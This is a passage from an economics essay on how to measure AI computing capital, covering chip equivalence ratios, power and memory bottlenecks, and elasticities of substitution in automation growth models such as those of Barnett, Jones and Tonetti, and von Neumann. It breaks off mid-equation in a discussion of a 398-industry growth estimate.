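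Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read them all, an H200 needs 15 and a B200 needs 9. The arithmetic for one token, about two operations per parameter, takes an H100 0.07 milliseconds. A chip that answers many requests together can use each reading of the parameters for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 295 requests on an H100 and 206 on an H200. One H200 equals 1.43 H100s when each chip handles fewer than about 200 requests at once, but one H100 when each handles more than 300 or when the work is training. One B200 equals 2.39 H100s in the first case and 2.27 in the second.

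This calculation leaves out the memory each conversation uses, which gives the H200 a further advantage. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that an H200 can deliver up to 1.9 times the output of an H100 on a model of this size.

The weights also depend on how developers store numbers. The B200 can do 9,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, a format the H100 has no special circuits for. If 4-bit arithmetic is accurate enough for the job, one B200 can do arithmetic as fast as about 4.5 H100s using 8-bit numbers.

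### A site that runs short of electricity

Separability requires that the number of H100s equivalent to one B200 not depend on how much electricity a data centre has. At a site with power to spare, one more B200 adds as much training capacity as 2.27 more H100s.

If a site full of H100s already uses all the power its grid connection can supply, one more H100 adds nothing, because there is no electricity to run it. One more B200 adds the equivalent of 0.84 of an H100 (2.27 − 1.43), because the operator can switch off 1.43 H100s to free the 1,000 watts it needs. At this site, no number of extra H100s is equal to one extra B200. If the operator replaces every H100 with B200s and keeps total power the same, capacity rises by 59%. At a site with plenty of power but a fixed number of places for chips, replacing every H100 raises capacity by 127%.

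Electricity at ordinary prices has little effect on the weights. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills 2026) lists an H100 at $2.73 an hour in October 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the power its chips do, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour an H100 uses about 11 cents' worth of electricity an hour. If a B200 earned 2.27 times as much as an H100, subtracting electricity costs from both chips' earnings would raise its weight from 2.27 to 2.31 H100s.

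The International Energy Agency reported in November 2026 that delays in grid connections and shortages of memory and chip packaging were all limiting the growth of data centres. Packaging is the step that joins processors and memory into a finished unit. The think tank IFP points out that older and newer Nvidia chips compete for much of the same memory and packaging capacity.

A single compute total does not show whether memory, packaging or power is the bottleneck, and the bottleneck determines what more investment can achieve. If memory is scarce, the computing power it can support depends on the chip, because each gigabyte supports about 25 trillion operations per second in an H100 or a B200 but only 14 trillion in an H200. If grid connections are scarce, buying more chips of the same kind raises the count of H100-equivalents without increasing the work done. A model in which investment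 buys "compute" at a given price assumes that memory, packaging and power all expand together.

### One machine, many outputs

The output of even a finished, fully powered machine depends on how quickly each user wants an answer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites test results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five requests, the same type of system produced about 800 tokens per second, or 161 per user, so total output differed by a factor of about 60.

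The ranking of chips can change too. In SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, a B200 slightly outperforms the newer B300 on one large model when each user receives 75 tokens per second, but the B300 leads at 100. The two chips ran different software in the first comparison, so hardware may not explain the result. But software and the way work is divided among chips also complicate a compute total, because they change output without changing the number of operations a chip can perform. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of splitting the work of running a model between two groups of chips, one for the steps that need the most arithmetic and one for those that need the most memory.

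*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) responds to these difficulties with an index of chips' performance when running models, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, uses this index and finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

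No fixed adjustment can correct the simpler count, because it has overstated progress in some periods and understated it in others. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, with data up to 2023, found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 20-fold in a decade and bandwidth about 5-fold, so a count of operations would overstate progress on work that depends on memory. In Li's more recent year, the count understated progress.

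### Where the count is good enough

Operations per second still measure what a chip contributes better than any physical unit measures the contribution of most other capital, such as an office block or a customer database. The B200's ratios to the H100 in arithmetic speed, memory and bandwidth are within about 6% of one another, which is much closer to Fisher's condition than the bakery and the bread factory were.

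The count is also accurate enough for some important questions. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a twofold error in the count changes the estimated date at which the world reaches a given capacity by only seven months. H100-equivalents are a reasonable measure for estimating when a company could train a model of a certain size, or which country has more AI hardware.

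Li's index illustrates how a total can become more reliable when it is built for a narrower purpose. A data centre that only runs models, rather than training them, resembles one of Baqaee and Farhi's islands, since its chips, memory and cables work together to make one product. An index built for that product can be nearly exact, but it would be wrong for training. Neither an index for running models nor one for training them can be added to lorries and warehouses without a price.

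### Capacity and market value

Weighting chips by rental price gives different results from weighting them by operations. In Mills's list, an older Nvidia chip, the A100, rents for up to $1.38 an hour, about half as much as an H100, though Epoch AI's method would count it as less than a third of one. An H200 rents for $3.62, a third more than an H100, although it is no faster at arithmetic. Rents are suitable weights for small changes, but they vary with scarcity. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which would help old chips keep their value.

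Korinek and McKelvey (2026) show in *Measuring the AI Economy* how far spending and capacity can diverge. They estimated how much electricity American AI data centres used, worked out how many chips of each type it could run, and valued the chips' time at hourly rents. On these estimates, spending on AI compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, while physical compute rose from 1.1 million to 10.7 million H100-equivalents. Spending per H100-equivalent fell by 40%. Because they kept the rent of each type of chip constant, the whole fall came from the switch to newer chips, which cost less per operation.

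Korinek and McKelvey then adjusted for quality. The price per token of the cheapest model at a given level of performance fell by 97% a year, but models used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year, so the price per answer fell by 94%. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as much AI output as a year earlier. In 2025, spending grew by 142%, physical compute by 214%, and quality-adjusted AI output by more than 2,000%. They caution that better benchmark scores may not bring equal gains in economic value.

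Only the 214% figure measures growth in hardware capacity. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) cites growth in spending and in quality-adjusted output as evidence of an unparalleled accumulation of AI capital, and therefore gives AI its own stock in a growth model. But most of the 2,000% comes from better software and the price adjustment, not from additional machines.

The book value of a company's chips can even fall while its computing capacity rises. Suppose a company buys chips for $100 million and the price of computing power then falls by 27% a year. After three years, the same capacity costs $39 million, so spending another $20 million adds 51% to the company's capacity. The book value of all its chips is now $70 million if it writes chips off evenly over six years, or $45 million if it does so over four. Book value has therefore fallen by 30% or 55%, although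 capacity has risen by half. The right number of years is uncertain, and Epoch AI describes the lifetime of AI hardware as a matter of controversy. This fall in book value is a gradual version of the sudden losses of value in the Alcalá simulations. A modeller who took K from such accounts would conclude that each unit of capital had become far more productive.

### Looking for AI in the national accounts

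National accounts have no separate entry for AI. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) treat AI as a combination of software, data and computing hardware. They propose two signs of its spread, the share of income that goes to AI-related capital and the rental price of that capital (what a firm pays to use it for a year).

Cloud computing distorts industry measures of capital and its return. If an insurer buys a server, the accounts record an investment and count the server as the insurer's capital, but if it pays a cloud company for the same computing, they record only an expense and count the server as the cloud company's capital. The accounts therefore understate how much capital the insurer uses and overstate the return on capital in the cloud industry. These two errors roughly cancel across the whole economy, unless cloud companies earn monopoly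 profits.

In American data, the share of income going to software capital began to rise sharply in 2017. Much of the rise in digital capital's share was in industries that produce software, and the share rose only modestly elsewhere. When Bontadini and colleagues counted other industries' cloud payments as capital income, the share in those industries rose appreciably, though the payments also cover computing unrelated to AI.

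They measured the rental price by what leading AI companies charged for 21 models between March 2023 and March 2026. On trend, the price per token fell 24.5% a year, or 38.5% after adjustment for capability, with a margin of error from 14% to 56%. They made the adjustment by dividing each price by the model's score on an Epoch AI index. That index has no natural zero, since Epoch AI set its scale by assigning 130 to one model and 150 to another. Adding 100 to every score would leave the gaps between models unchanged but make the adjusted price fall more slowly.

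Their formula for the rental price also appears to have a sign reversed. It subtracts the yearly fall in the price of AI capital, but owners must charge more when they expect their equipment to lose value. With a required return of 5%, depreciation of 15.6% and a price fall of 38.5%, their formula gives a negative rent, while the standard formula gives a yearly rent of 59% of the purchase price. The price index does not use this formula, so the error would not affect it.

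Bontadini and colleagues also estimated how easily firms in 12 countries substituted between inputs from 1998 to 2007 and from 2011 to 2019. The elasticity of substitution between total capital and labour was 0.54, and every elasticity stayed below 1 when they separated computing and software from other capital. Their estimates imply that if computing and software became 10% cheaper each year, labour's share of costs would rise and the share of computing and software would reach zero within 30 years. A share of exactly zero suggests that they have extended the equations too far, and they warn that AI could change the technology the estimates describe. Their appendix shows that a production function of total capital and total labour exists only in special cases, such as when each task goes entirely to whichever of the two does it more cheaply.

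### AI as its own type of capital

Luduvice and Pinheiro, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, needed a price for the separate AI stock in their model. They estimated how the launch prices of AI chips vary with speed, memory and power use, and treated the remaining differences between years as changes in price for the same quality. This improves on counting operations because it puts a value on the H200's extra memory. They found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024, or 27% a year.

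The price of "AI capital" falls by 27% a year if it is measured by chips, 38.5% if by the leading models, and 94% if by the cheapest model at a fixed level of performance. After five years at these rates, a dollar would buy about 5 times, 11 times or a million times as much as at the start. Each rate can be reasonable for a different question, but an economic model with one stock of AI capital can use only one of them.

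To estimate the quantity of AI capital, Luduvice and Pinheiro divided yearly investment in AI companies by their price index for chips and allowed for depreciation of 15.6% a year. The stock grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, at 2019 prices. The investment figures include mergers, purchases of minority stakes and public share offerings. A takeover does not change the number of chips in the world, so the stock partly measures financial deals.

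The series was too short to estimate a production function, so they used official figures for computers and related equipment instead. They then chose the function's parameters to match, among other things, labour's share of income, the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages, and equal returns on different types of capital. The resulting elasticities of substitution were 0.24 between skilled labour and equipment, 0.89 between AI and the combination of those two, and 2.7 between all three together and less skilled labour.

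Their conclusion that AI complements skilled work rests on the elasticity of 0.89, which is fragile. If AI becomes 97% cheaper, its income relative to that of skilled labour and equipment falls by about a third with an elasticity of 0.89, but rises by almost half with an elasticity of 1.11, which would make AI a substitute. Distinguishing between the two requires a good measure of what AI capital earns. The model largely assumes those earnings, by requiring a dollar of AI capital to earn the same return after depreciation as a dollar of buildings. A standard statistical test did not reject the model, but the accounting critique applies to that result, since many of the targets are income shares and returns from the same accounts. The model also needs separate totals for buildings, equipment and AI, for which Fisher's conditions are stricter than for a single total.

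One of the model's predictions depends on the units used to measure inputs. When Luduvice and Pinheiro doubled the weight on AI in the production function, long-run output fell by 1.9%, whereas halving the price of AI raised it by 1%. They attribute the loss to the economy's reliance on an input it has little of. But whether an economy has little AI capital compared with skilled labour and equipment depends on how each is measured. Luduvice and Pinheiro measure every input relative to its average over their sample, and a different reference period could turn the 1.9% loss into a gain.

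## Whether one elasticity of substitution holds for very large changes

Economists measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, from small changes around today's mix of inputs, but AI forecasts often use the same σ for hundredfold or thousandfold increases. Baqaee and Farhi showed why σ generally does not stay constant over such a range. In an economy with many firms, σ between two inputs is a weighted average of more basic elasticities, and the weights change as the inputs do.

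### An average with moving weights

When machines become cheaper relative to labour, an economy can start using more machines per worker in two ways. Firms can change their own methods, or customers can switch to products whose makers already use many machines. If one layer of firms sells to consumers, and all firms find it equally easy to change methods, Baqaee and Farhi's formula for two inputs becomes

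σ = χθ + (1 − χ)ε.

Here θ is the elasticity between products (how readily customers swap one for another) and ε is the elasticity inside firms. The weight χ measures how much firms differ:

χ = Σ λᵢ(sᵢ − s)² / [s(1 − s)],

where λᵢ is firm i's share of sales, sᵢ is the share of its costs that goes to machines, and s is the same share for the whole economy. If all firms use the same mix of inputs, χ is 0, because switching between products does not change the economy's mix. If every firm uses either machines alone or labour alone, χ is 1 and only customers' choices matter.

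As machines get cheaper, firms that use many of them gain sales and every firm's costs change, so χ changes. The average can move anywhere between the smallest and largest of the basic elasticities, but not outside that range.

### Barnett's estimate for remote work

In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025), Matthew Barnett asked how much the US economy would grow if AI could do all the work that needs only a computer and an internet connection. He used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a government database of occupations, and it labelled 34% of them as remote. He then combined remote and on-site labour in a CES function and multiplied the remote labour by 100 to 1,000 to represent tens of billions of digital workers.

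In Barnett's optimistic case, where σ is 10, the function gives about 31 times today's output for a hundredfold increase in remote labour and about 300 times for a thousandfold increase. Barnett predicts only that output would grow more than tenfold. In his pessimistic case, where σ is 0.5, output cannot rise above about 1.5 times today's level if the on-site workforce stays the same, or about 1.9 times if half of the displaced remote workers take on-site jobs, as he assumes.

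Barnett's main evidence for a high σ came from the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that was because some people stopped working altogether. When he fitted his function to US data from 2008 onwards, he got a σ of 12.9, which he advised readers to take "with a huge grain of salt". As a second guide, he used the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour. A review of 682 estimates found that most lay between 1 and 3, and suggested a true value of about 4 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish low estimates.

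### Adding one layer of firms

A critic of the article replied that even if σ is about 10 today, it need not stay there. The critic replaced Barnett's single function with two kinds of firm, accountants and bricklayers, which both use some remote and some on-site labour. A CES function combines their products into final output. The table lists the critic's four versions of this model and the output each implies when remote labour rises a thousandfold.

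| Remote share of costs, accounting and bricklaying | θ, between products | ε, inside firms | σ at the start | Output, as a multiple of its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 10 | 10 | 10 | About 300 |
| 99% and 1% | 10 | 0.25 | 9.6 | About 230 |
| 99% and 1% | 10 | 0.01 | 9.6 | 50 to 60 |
| 75% and 25% | 44 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

A 10% increase in remote labour raises output by a little over 3% in the first three versions and by about 4% in the fourth. An economist with data on changes of that size could hardly tell the versions apart.

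The starting values of σ follow from the formula. In the second and third versions χ is 0.96, so σ is close to the elasticity between products. In the fourth version the two kinds of firm are more alike and χ is only 0.23, but θ is 44, so σ is still about 10. As remote labour becomes abundant, customers switch to accounting, which uses more of it. Once accounting firms make nearly everything, customers have little left to switch from, so χ falls towards 0 and σ falls towards 0.01.

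In the fourth version, on-site labour initially receives 58% of income, and accounting needs 25 cents' worth of on-site labour per dollar of output. If every on-site worker moves to accounting, output can reach at most 0.58 ÷ 0.25, or about 2.3 times its starting level. Remote labour has to rise only about fourfold to reach that limit, and the rest of the thousandfold increase adds no output.

The fourth version is very artificial. With a θ of 44, a 1% rise in the price of bricklaying relative to accounting would cut purchases of bricklaying by 44% relative to accounting, so buyers would have to see the two as nearly interchangeable. Yet within each firm, almost no substitution is possible. The version proves that a high σ today does not rule out a low limit, but it gives no reason to expect a limit of 2.3. In the third version, which is less contrived, output still grows more than fiftyfold.

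### What industries' purchases suggest

Estimates from industry data are far below both 44 and 10. To study how shocks spread through the economy, Baqaee and Farhi use an elasticity of 0.9 between the industries that consumers buy from, 0.5 between the materials an industry buys and its own labour and capital taken together, and 0.001 between different materials. The economist Enghin Atalay also found values close to zero for the inputs that American industries buy from one another.

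These figures are a more serious problem for Barnett than the accountants and bricklayers are. An average of numbers below 1 cannot be 10, so if the figures describe the economy well, σ between remote and on-site work is already below 1 and does not have to fall. But they mostly describe adjustment over a few years, and firms can change much more over decades.

The critic also objected to the pandemic evidence. The tasks that moved online were the easiest to do from home, so they are weak evidence about whether remote work could replace the others. Large government payments also supported spending during the pandemic. More fundamentally, an accountant who works from her kitchen is doing the same task in a different place. The data count this as less on-site labour and more remote labour, although one kind of work has not replaced another.

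Barnett partly anticipated this. He acknowledged that output may have held up because many tasks were suitable for remote work all along, and that official statistics may have missed a fall in quality when, for example, doctors saw patients by video. The first possibility changes the numbers a lot, though he argued that it makes little difference because a larger share of remote tasks would also make automation more valuable. If remote tasks are 60% of the total and σ is 0.5, his method gives a limit of about 4.4 times today's output, which would be extraordinary but far below 300 times.

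Barnett's pessimistic value for σ, 0.5, is also uncertain. He took it from studies of food and other goods, reasoning that few things are harder to replace than food. The critic traced the figure to a paper on inflation targeting in developing countries, which assumed a value between 0.34 and 0.6 rather than estimating it. In response, Barnett corrected an error in his code and said he would vary how many displaced workers find on-site jobs. His article still uses a single constant σ in each scenario.

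### Baumol's cost disease

Other economists start from a low σ and ask how much growth automation can still produce. In the 1960s, William Baumol pointed out that activities whose productivity hardly improves, such as live music, take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. Farming is the usual example of an industry whose share shrinks as its productivity rises, since mechanisation made food so cheap that agriculture now accounts for only 1% or 2% of American output. Barnett's counterexample is the British textile industry, which grew in importance when machines made cloth cheaper. When an industry's product gets cheaper, its share of spending falls if σ between that product and others is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1.

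Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in a paper first circulated in 2017. Their model divides production into tasks with σ below 1, and machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Automation raises capital's share of income because machines do more tasks, but it also makes the automated tasks cheaper, which lowers capital's share. If these two effects balance, growth can be steady for as long as automation continues, even though machines eventually do almost all tasks.

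The growth rate in that case is x/(1 − σ), where x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If x is 1%, output per person grows by 2% a year when σ is 0.5 and by 5% when σ is 0.8. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes this growth as bounded by the sectors that are difficult to improve. It also describes a newer model, with a network of innovating industries, in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

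### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti put numbers on this kind of model. In their version, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The output of task i is

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ,

where Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour assigned to the task, and ψₖᵢ and ψₗᵢ are their productivities in it. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a person.

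Official statistics do not record when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

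National accounts imply that the effective contribution of an hour of labour grew by 2.3% a year. By the formula above, with σ at 0.3, concentrating people on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or 2.4% a year, which leaves nothing for people getting better at the tasks they still did. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so that growth must have come from better machines. Since capital received about 35% of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

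The calculation is ingenious, but several of its inputs are weak. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic". If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines' progress and people's would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs first, and that capital and labour earn their marginal products. The accounting critique applies to the assumption about marginal products.

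The results also depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The middle column below comes from Jones and Tonetti. The last column uses their formula for the rise in output if machines could do half of all paid work, worth a third of GDP, at no cost. Output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is that work's share of GDP.

| σ between tasks | TFP growth lost without automation after 1950 (at least) | Gain in output from unlimited cognitive work |
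|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 87% | Just under 20% |
| 0.5 | 134% | 50% |

A loss of 134% means productivity would have fallen. The 50% gain in the last row is almost the same as Barnett's pessimistic limit, because he used the same formula with a share of 34%. The σ he considered unrealistically low is well above the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks at 0.5 in January 2026, but changed it to 0.3 in March. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that a later version uses 0.2. Nobody has estimated σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from estimates of σ between capital and labour, which are mostly 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ between tasks because the estimates include the effect of switching tasks from people to machines.

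They also point out that computers' share of income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power had grown enormously. A low σ would produce this fall, but the figures largely predate the boom in data centres. Korinek and McKelvey found that spending on AI compute grew rapidly while its cost per unit fell, which suggests that the share can also rise when computers take on new tasks.

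### Simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to simulate future growth, with both research and goods production being automated. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives higher growth rates for this faster scenario, reaching 13% a year by 2040.

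The slow scenario changes little from version to version because each version has to match the same history. Output per person in 2060 is between 13% and 19% above its previous trend. Projections for the distant future differ much more. In the January version, with σ at 0.5, growth in the baseline accelerated until output became infinite. In the March version, with σ at 0.3 and the other parameters refitted, growth eventually settled at about 19% a year.

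According to a rough formula in the March version, growth accelerates without limit if 0.5% + x/(1 − σ) is greater than the economy's initial growth rate of 3%. With x at 1.7%, that happens when σ is above about 0.32. No existing estimate of σ is precise enough to determine whether it is above or below 0.32.

Past growth would not settle the question either. In the slow scenario, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always do 3% of them. Growth explodes in the first case and falls to 0.5% a year in the second, but the two paths look the same for about 75 years.

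### Why σ can also rise

Adding detail can also raise a forecast. Suppose driverless taxis provide 1% of a city's rides and use no labour, while ordinary taxi firms spend 35% of their costs on machines. Let ε be 0.5 and θ be 5, since passengers care little who is driving. Baqaee and Farhi's formula then gives a σ of 0.58 between machines and labour. An economist who measured this value would conclude that the number of drivers limits the number of rides. But if driverless taxis grow to half the market and ordinary firms' cost shares stay the same, σ rises to about 2.7, and the industry can keep growing without more drivers.

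Displaced workers can also raise the limit by taking up other work. The gain from unlimited cognitive work is just under 20% if the people who used to do it produce nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the gain would be about 48%. Many could not switch quickly, so the true gain is probably in between.

New products are harder to include. Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks and treat inventions as new ways of doing them. A satellite-guided tractor, for example, is a new way to till the soil. In their model, adding a new essential task could reduce output by adding another possible weak link. They also tried a version in which people invent new goods, but it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions. In reality, customers can also stop buying things that need scarce labour, and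 inventors have good reason to give them alternatives.

Easier substitution may even slow the spread of automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve at a task as they collect data on it. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms direct more capital to the tasks with little data, because those tasks limit total output. Automation therefore keeps spreading, and capital's share of income rises despite the Baumol effect. When tasks are easier to substitute, firms can direct capital to tasks that already have plenty of data, and automation may stay confined to those.

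The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks the debate about σ misses the main issue. The blogger expects robots to be able to do general physical work around 2030, and argues that the remaining bottlenecks will then be things like energy, so σ between human and automated tasks will no longer matter. The blogger therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The logic is sound if robots arrive on that schedule. But Jones and Tonetti expect tasks such as rewiring old buildings and caring for people with dementia to need humans for at least several more decades, and estimating σ can't settle that disagreement.

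The blogger's point about energy also shows a limitation of the weak-link models. They divide work into many tasks but, like the simpler task models, have a single stock of capital, K, that firms can assign to any task. Real machines are less flexible, so a shortage of one kind, such as transformers for data centres, can limit output even when no human task does. The models leave out these bottlenecks and, in that respect, overstate output.

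### Bottlenecks without a capital total

The basic bottleneck argument does not depend on K, as the house inspector example showed. If every product that customers will accept takes at least h hours of human work per unit, and people work H hours in total, output cannot exceed H/h. The limit of 2.3 in the accounting example comes from this calculation, with accounting as the product that uses the least on-site labour.

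h is hard to know because it depends on the least labour-intensive product that people will accept and on methods that may not exist yet. It falls to zero if machines become able to do the last essential task, or if people stop wanting whatever requires that task. Engineers and care workers can provide better evidence about h than national accounts can, because they can say which steps still need a person and how long those steps take.

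Calibrated growth rates depend much more on the aggregate. To predict how fast output approaches its limit, a modeller must choose a σ for every mix of inputs between today's economy and an almost fully automated one, but the data cover only mixes close to today's. The choice hardly matters for a 10% increase in remote labour, but for a thousandfold increase, models that start with nearly the same σ can differ by a factor of more than 100.

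## Growth under full automation, calculated without a capital total

Once machines do all the work, forecasting growth requires an estimate of how quickly machines, chips, power stations and factories can produce more of themselves. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between people and machines is no longer needed. In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate this rate of growth with a model that has no capital total and no aggregate production function.

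Von Neumann's model describes an economy as a list of production processes, each defined by the goods it uses and the goods it produces. The model assumes that doubling the inputs doubles the output, natural resources never run out, and people consume only what production requires. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand all its goods in proportion when producers reinvest all their output.

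### Two goods that make each other

Suppose an economy has only machines and chips and needs no people. The table lists the stocks that producers must have in place throughout the year.

| Stock needed | To make one machine a year | To make one chip a year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1 | 2 |
| Chips | 1 | 1 |

An economy with 200 machines and 100 chips can use all of them to make 100 chips in the first year. It then has 200 of each, exactly enough to make 200 machines in the second year. After two years it has 400 machines and 200 chips, twice what it started with, and it can repeat the process. Doubling every two years is growth of about 41% a year. Both stocks can also grow at that rate every year if the economy keeps about 141 machines for every 100 chips.

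For a longer list of goods, the calculation needs a matrix. Let x be the list of goods made in a year and B the table above, so that Bx is the list of stocks needed. If every stock grows at the rate g, each year's output is g times the stock, or x = gBx. Multiplying x by B therefore multiplies every amount in x by 1/g, which makes 1/g an eigenvalue of B. The eigenvalues λ satisfy (1 − λ)² = 2, so they are 1 + √2 and 1 − √2. Only 1 + √2, about 2.414, gives positive amounts of both goods, so the growth rate is 1/2.414, or 41.4% a year. If 10% of each stock wears out every year, the growth rate is 31.4%.

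No plan can sustain growth above 41.4% a year. If each machine counts as 1 unit and each chip as 1.414, a machine-maker ties up 2.414 units to make 1 unit a year, and a chip-maker ties up 3.414 units to make 1.414. Both processes yield 41.4% a year, so no combination of them can increase the total number of units faster than that.

These weights are also the prices at which both industries earn the same return. In Sraffa's system, technology alone determines prices and the interest rate when nobody earns a wage, so the calculation avoids the circularity that Robinson found in the textbook theory.

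While both stocks grow at the same rate, a capital total grows at that rate too, whatever weights it uses. If every item counts as one unit, the economy's 141 machines and 100 chips total 241 units, and it makes 100 units a year, which is growth of 41%. If a chip counts as ten machines, the total is 1,141 units and the economy makes 473 a year, which is also 41%. The AK formula is therefore exact on this path. When the stocks grow at different rates, the growth of the total depends on the weights. An economy with 100 machines and 100 chips can make 100 more machines in a year, which is growth of 50% if a chip counts as one machine and 9% if it counts as ten.

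### One job that only people can do

Now suppose that making each machine or chip also takes a year of one person's work, and that the workforce is 1,000. The economy starts with 141 machines and 100 chips, 10% of which wear out each year. It makes 100 goods in the first year, and production grows by 31% a year until it reaches 1,000, a little over eight years later. Any further machines would stand idle because nobody is left to work with them. From then on, production can grow only as fast as the workforce.

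If each good took only a thousandth as much human work, the limit would be a million goods a year, and the economy would take about 34 years to reach it. The amount of work per good determines how long fast growth lasts, but any fixed amount per good eventually ends it. Machine production stops growing even if only chips require human work, because machines need chips. But machines and chips can keep multiplying if the only thing that requires human work is haircuts.

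Rebelo's *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (1990, journal version 1991) gave the general condition. Growth can continue without technical progress if the economy has a "core" of capital goods that producers can make at constant returns to scale without using anything in fixed supply, directly or indirectly. A robot that needs a part only people can make is therefore outside the core. Rebelo wanted to explain why countries grow at different rates and was not writing about automation. His core included human skills, which people can accumulate through education.

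In his basic model, capital alone produces capital goods, while capital and land together produce consumer goods. More land raises the level of consumption but not its growth rate. Capital becomes steadily cheaper relative to consumer goods, so the growth rate of income depends on which goods economists measure it in.

### When robots can replace their own makers

The core condition leaves open whether firms would choose to automate. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, answered this for an economy with many consumer goods and separate industries for machines, robots and education. In their model, robots can do every job, but firms use them only where they are cheaper than people.

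Everything then depends on how robots are made. Suppose robot-makers combine machines and labour with a σ of 0.5 and equal weights. Even with unlimited machines, a unit of robot services takes half a unit of labour to produce. If a unit of robot services can do more than half a unit of labour, robots can replace their own makers and still have work to spare. If it does less, robot production will always need people. Ray and Mookherjee call this the self-replication condition. For a CES function with weight α on machines, it is

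ν > (1 − α)^(σ/(1−σ)),

where ν is the amount of labour that a unit of robot services replaces. With equal weights and a σ of 0.3, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.74. If σ is 1 or more, the condition always holds.

When the condition holds, the price of robots can't rise indefinitely relative to the cost of renting machines. Human wages would rise as labour became scarce, so firms in every growing industry would eventually turn to robots. If some households are also patient enough to keep saving, income per person grows without limit. When the condition fails, robots get more expensive as wages rise, which holds automation back.

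In an earlier version of the paper, Ray and Mookherjee point out that their economy eventually behaves "as if" it had an AK production function. Its overall σ between capital and labour exceeds 1 even if σ is below 1 in every industry. Other modellers assume a high σ for the whole economy, but here it results from firms replacing people one industry at a time. The model still aggregates capital, because it treats all machines as one uniform good that can move between industries, and all robot services as another. Using two capital totals is better than using one, but each still combines different kinds of machines or robots.

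Critics of the capital aggregate have reached a similar conclusion about full automation. In 1985, Ian Steedman, an economist in Sraffa's tradition, replied to an argument by Tessa Morris-Suzuki that profit comes from unpaid human labour and therefore cannot survive full automation. He described an economy with three recipes:

- 1 software and 1 hardware make 5 software
- 3 software and 5 hardware make 8 hardware
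- 1 software and 2 hardware make 1 consumer good.

Production uses up all the software and hardware each period. If making software also takes a unit of labour, and wages are half the net output, owners earn 13.3% a period. If it takes no labour, they earn 31.7%, even though the economy has no workers whose labour could be the source of profit. The 31.7% is also the von Neumann growth rate of software and hardware in this example. Steedman was criticising the labour theory of value, but his calculation, which doesn't use K, also supports the AI models' first conclusion.

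### An estimate from 398 industries

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, applied von Neumann's calculation to the United States in a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used official tables for 2017 that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, together with data on their equipment and buildings. His equation is

x = Ux + Wx + gBx,

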